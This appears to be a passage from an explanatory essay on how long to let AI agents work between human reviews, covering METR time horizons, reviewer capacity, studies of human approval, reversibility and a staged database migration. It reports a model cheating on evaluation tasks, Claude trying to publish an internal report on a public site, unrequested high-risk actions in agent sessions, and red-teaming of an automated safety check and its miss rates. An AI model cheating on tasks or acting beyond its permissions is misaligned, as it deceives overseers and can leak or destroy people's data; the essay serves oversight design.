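METR warns that the task suite it used for these figures can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person that long, according to Metavert, and METR's range for the early Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

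In November 2026, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. A long horizon on tasks that software can score is therefore a poor reason to give a system a long window for work that requires judgment.

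Work inside companies is also messier than test tasks. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data like these to argue that projections based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real tasks that agents can finish. Because the two sets of tasks differ, the comparison can't show how inaccurate METR's figures are for METR's own tasks. But anyone setting an approval window needs the success rate for the work at hand, which OpenAI's figures show can vary widely within one company.

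A team can estimate a system's success rate from its own records. If the system has completed 16 of 20 similar jobs correctly, its observed success rate is 80 percent, but with so few jobs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Very high reliability is much harder to establish. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to estimate one.

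Cutting windows to a few minutes may also gain little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for an AI hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the same is true of windows, a manager who shortens them from 30 minutes of human work to 5 will mainly get more interruptions.

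None of these figures measures whether an action is permitted. Deleting a database takes one command, which a capable system will almost certainly run correctly even if nobody wanted the database deleted.

### Review capacity

Ten agents that each stop once an hour for a six-minute review take up all of one person's time. With n agents, r minutes per review and a share a of her time available for reviewing, the shortest window a manager can sustain is:

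shortest window = n × r ÷ a

If she can spare a quarter of her time for ten agents, each window must last at least 10 × 6 ÷ 0.25 = 240 minutes, or four hours. At five times human speed, an agent does about 20 hours of human work in that time.

By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 4 agents at once, and more than 10 percent at least 16, according to a Russian news report on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On the assumptions above, 4 agents need windows of at least 96 minutes and 16 need more than six hours. Six minutes may also be too short for a proper review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human effort to correct.

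Longer windows save less time than the formula suggests because each review covers more work. Suppose the manager needs three minutes to remember what an agent is doing, plus three minutes for every hour it has worked. An hourly review takes 6 minutes and a four-hourly one takes 15. Reviewing ten agents therefore takes 60 minutes per hour with hourly checks and about 38 with four-hourly ones. The total stays above 30 however long the windows are, because she still has to read all the work. If she has only 15 minutes an hour for reviews, she can't keep up with more than five agents.

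The time an agent spends waiting for a reviewer's answer is equivalent to a lead time in a project schedule. The wait usually matters little for one agent, but delays can add up when several agents share a reviewer. If ten agents reach a checkpoint at nine o'clock and each review takes six minutes, the last agent waits 54 minutes for its turn. Starting the agents six minutes apart avoids the queue.

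### What human reviewers catch

The capacity formula assumes that a review finds the mistakes it is meant to find. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an AI assistant for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both, and some did neither.

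| Human involvement | Tasks with a correct result |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Approve or correct each action | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 47% |
| Both | 56% |

These overall differences were not statistically significant, but the results for individual tasks show what each kind of review can and can't do.

In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Approving each action could not fix this, and nobody limited to that kind of review got a correct result, compared with 10 to 13 percent of people who could edit the plan. A reviewer who sees only the next action is unlikely to notice that another is missing.

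The trip-planning task went wrong for a different reason. The plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Results were correct 6 percent of the time with no human involvement and 23 percent of the time when people approved each action without editing the plan.

People could also make a good plan worse. The original plan for the alarm task was correct, and the assistant succeeded 95 percent of the time when left alone, compared with 75 percent when people could edit the plan but not the actions. On the three tasks with imperfect plans, only 3 to 27 percent of each group judged correctly whether to trust the plan. People also reported more mental effort when they were involved in both stages.

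Human approval becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

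Anthropic ran the same commands through the automated check in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that the check had missed. Together, a person and the check would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they could not lose their own files by mistake, so they may have been less careful than usual. If people who click quickly also see more requests, fatigue explains only part of the fall from 17 to 5 percent. Even so, these problems do not easily explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6 and 89 percent.

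In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97 percent of permission requests for single actions but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents. This difference is a reason to ask for a few substantial approvals instead of many small ones, even though plans may just need changes more often. People evidently push back when they have enough to judge.

Experienced Claude Code users appear to have moved on their own from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Anthropic studied their behavior in an earlier report, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 or more did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it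 more often, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is the work an agent does between one message from the user and the next.) However, people who keep using a product for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

None of these studies varied the approval interval itself. The study by He and colleagues compared approving every action with approving none. Anthropic's experiment showed how attention changes over a session, but all its testers approved actions one at a time. A more direct test would give reviewers the same work, with the same hidden mistakes, in blocks of 5, 30 and 120 minutes.

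### Harm

However reliable the system is, the window has to end before the first action that can't reasonably be undone. The plan determines when that point comes, so it could be after three minutes of work or three days.

Suppose a deletion has a 1 percent chance of being a mistake, and a mistake would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000. A review costs $20 of the manager's time and saves $200 on average, even if she catches only one mistake in ten. Temporary files aren't worth reviewing, even if the system gets them wrong 20 percent of the time, because each mistake costs only $5.

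Anthropic used a scale of this kind to grade actions in real sessions. A fully reversible act inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, rated 0. Deleting rows from a live database rated 7, and leaking a company's entire source code rated 10 because a leak can't be undone. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained an act rated 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the actions.

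Whether an action is reversible can change during the work. The manager can restore a deleted database from its backup, or replace a deleted backup by copying the database, but she can't recover the data if the system deletes both, even though each deletion looked safe on its own.

### When the manager can't review often enough

Suppose the manager can spend a quarter of her time reviewing ten agents. She can review each one every four hours, but the work needs hourly checks. She can close that gap in four ways.

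She can run **fewer agents**. If she has fifteen minutes an hour for reviewing, she can cover two agents at six minutes each. This always works, but eight agents' worth of work doesn't get done.

With narrower permissions, an AI system can run longer before its first harmful act. A system without the password to the live database can't damage that database during a four-hour window. It can still waste those four hours, and it may keep asking for access it needs. People tend to respond to frequent requests by loosening the rules. As of June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Permissions should therefore cover everything the job needs from the start.

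A **reversible workspace**, such as a copy of the database, makes mistakes easy to undo. The manager can then accept a window in which the system has only an even chance of success, because after a failure she only has to make a fresh copy. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls isolated workspaces safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure each new capability. A copy does not prevent leaks. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked the attempt.

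Automated checks can take over part of the review. If tests cut the manager's share from six minutes to a minute and a half, she can check ten agents every hour in a quarter of her time. The tests have to be good, since she will no longer see most of the work. Anthropic's check let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. A 7 percent miss rate may be acceptable for commands that affect only a copy, but it is too high for deleting the only original.

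Copies and narrow permissions are the better starting point because they limit the damage even when nobody notices a mistake. Automated checks can then save review time on the work inside those limits. If the remaining risk is too high, the manager should run fewer agents.

### A database migration in four windows

The instrument team's 40,000 test records show how the limits work together. Suppose a person would need 40 minutes for the survey, three hours to write the conversion program and half an hour for the trial, and that the AI system has the same time horizons as Opus 4.5.

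| Window | Work | What the system may change | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey the records, write the program, convert 500 copied records | Its own workspace | After the trial |
| 2 | Convert all 40,000 records, in batches of 1,000 | The new database, which nobody uses yet | After a comparison of every record |
| 3 | Convert late additions, switch the team over, run tests | Which database the team uses | After the tests, with the old database intact |
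| 4 | Delete the old database | The old database | When the deletion is done |

Window 1, the trial, would take a person 4 hours 10 minutes, so the system has only a slightly better than even chance of getting it all right. A manager who insisted on an 80 percent chance would have to stop it after about 49 minutes, soon after the survey. She doesn't need to stop it there, because the system can only read the old database and a failed trial would waste little more than computing time. The separate program that checks the results picks the 500 records at random, so the system can't choose easy ones.

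**Full conversion.** If the trial finds no errors in 500 random records, the manager can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent (3 ÷ 500), which could still mean 240 bad records among the 40,000. The separate program therefore compares every record after the full conversion. The AI system can run this window overnight without her, since the team can empty the new database and start again. If two old records give different readings for the same test, the system lists them and leaves the choice to an engineer.

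The switch, on day 15, takes only a few minutes, but going back takes longer with each day of use. If the team adds 30 records a day and needs two minutes to re-enter each one in the old database, each day adds an hour of work. If the manager will accept three hours of re-entry, she has three days to decide whether to keep the new database. She also approves one reversal in advance. If the system's tests fail in the first ten minutes, it can switch the team back without asking her. She watches the switch herself, in line with Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes to live systems, even in auto mode.

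Deleting the old database gets its own window, although it is the easiest step in the project. The manager waits until the team has used the new database for a month and the IT department has restored a backup of the old one. She then checks the database name in the command and grants permission that expires the same day.

If she had approved the plan's 120 steps one by one, the deletion would have been the last request. Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty well before they reached that many requests. With four windows, she might spend 15 minutes reviewing the trial, 20 on the full comparison, 20 on the switch and 5 on the deletion. If the laboratory had ten such databases to move, she would spend about ten hours on reviews over several weeks.
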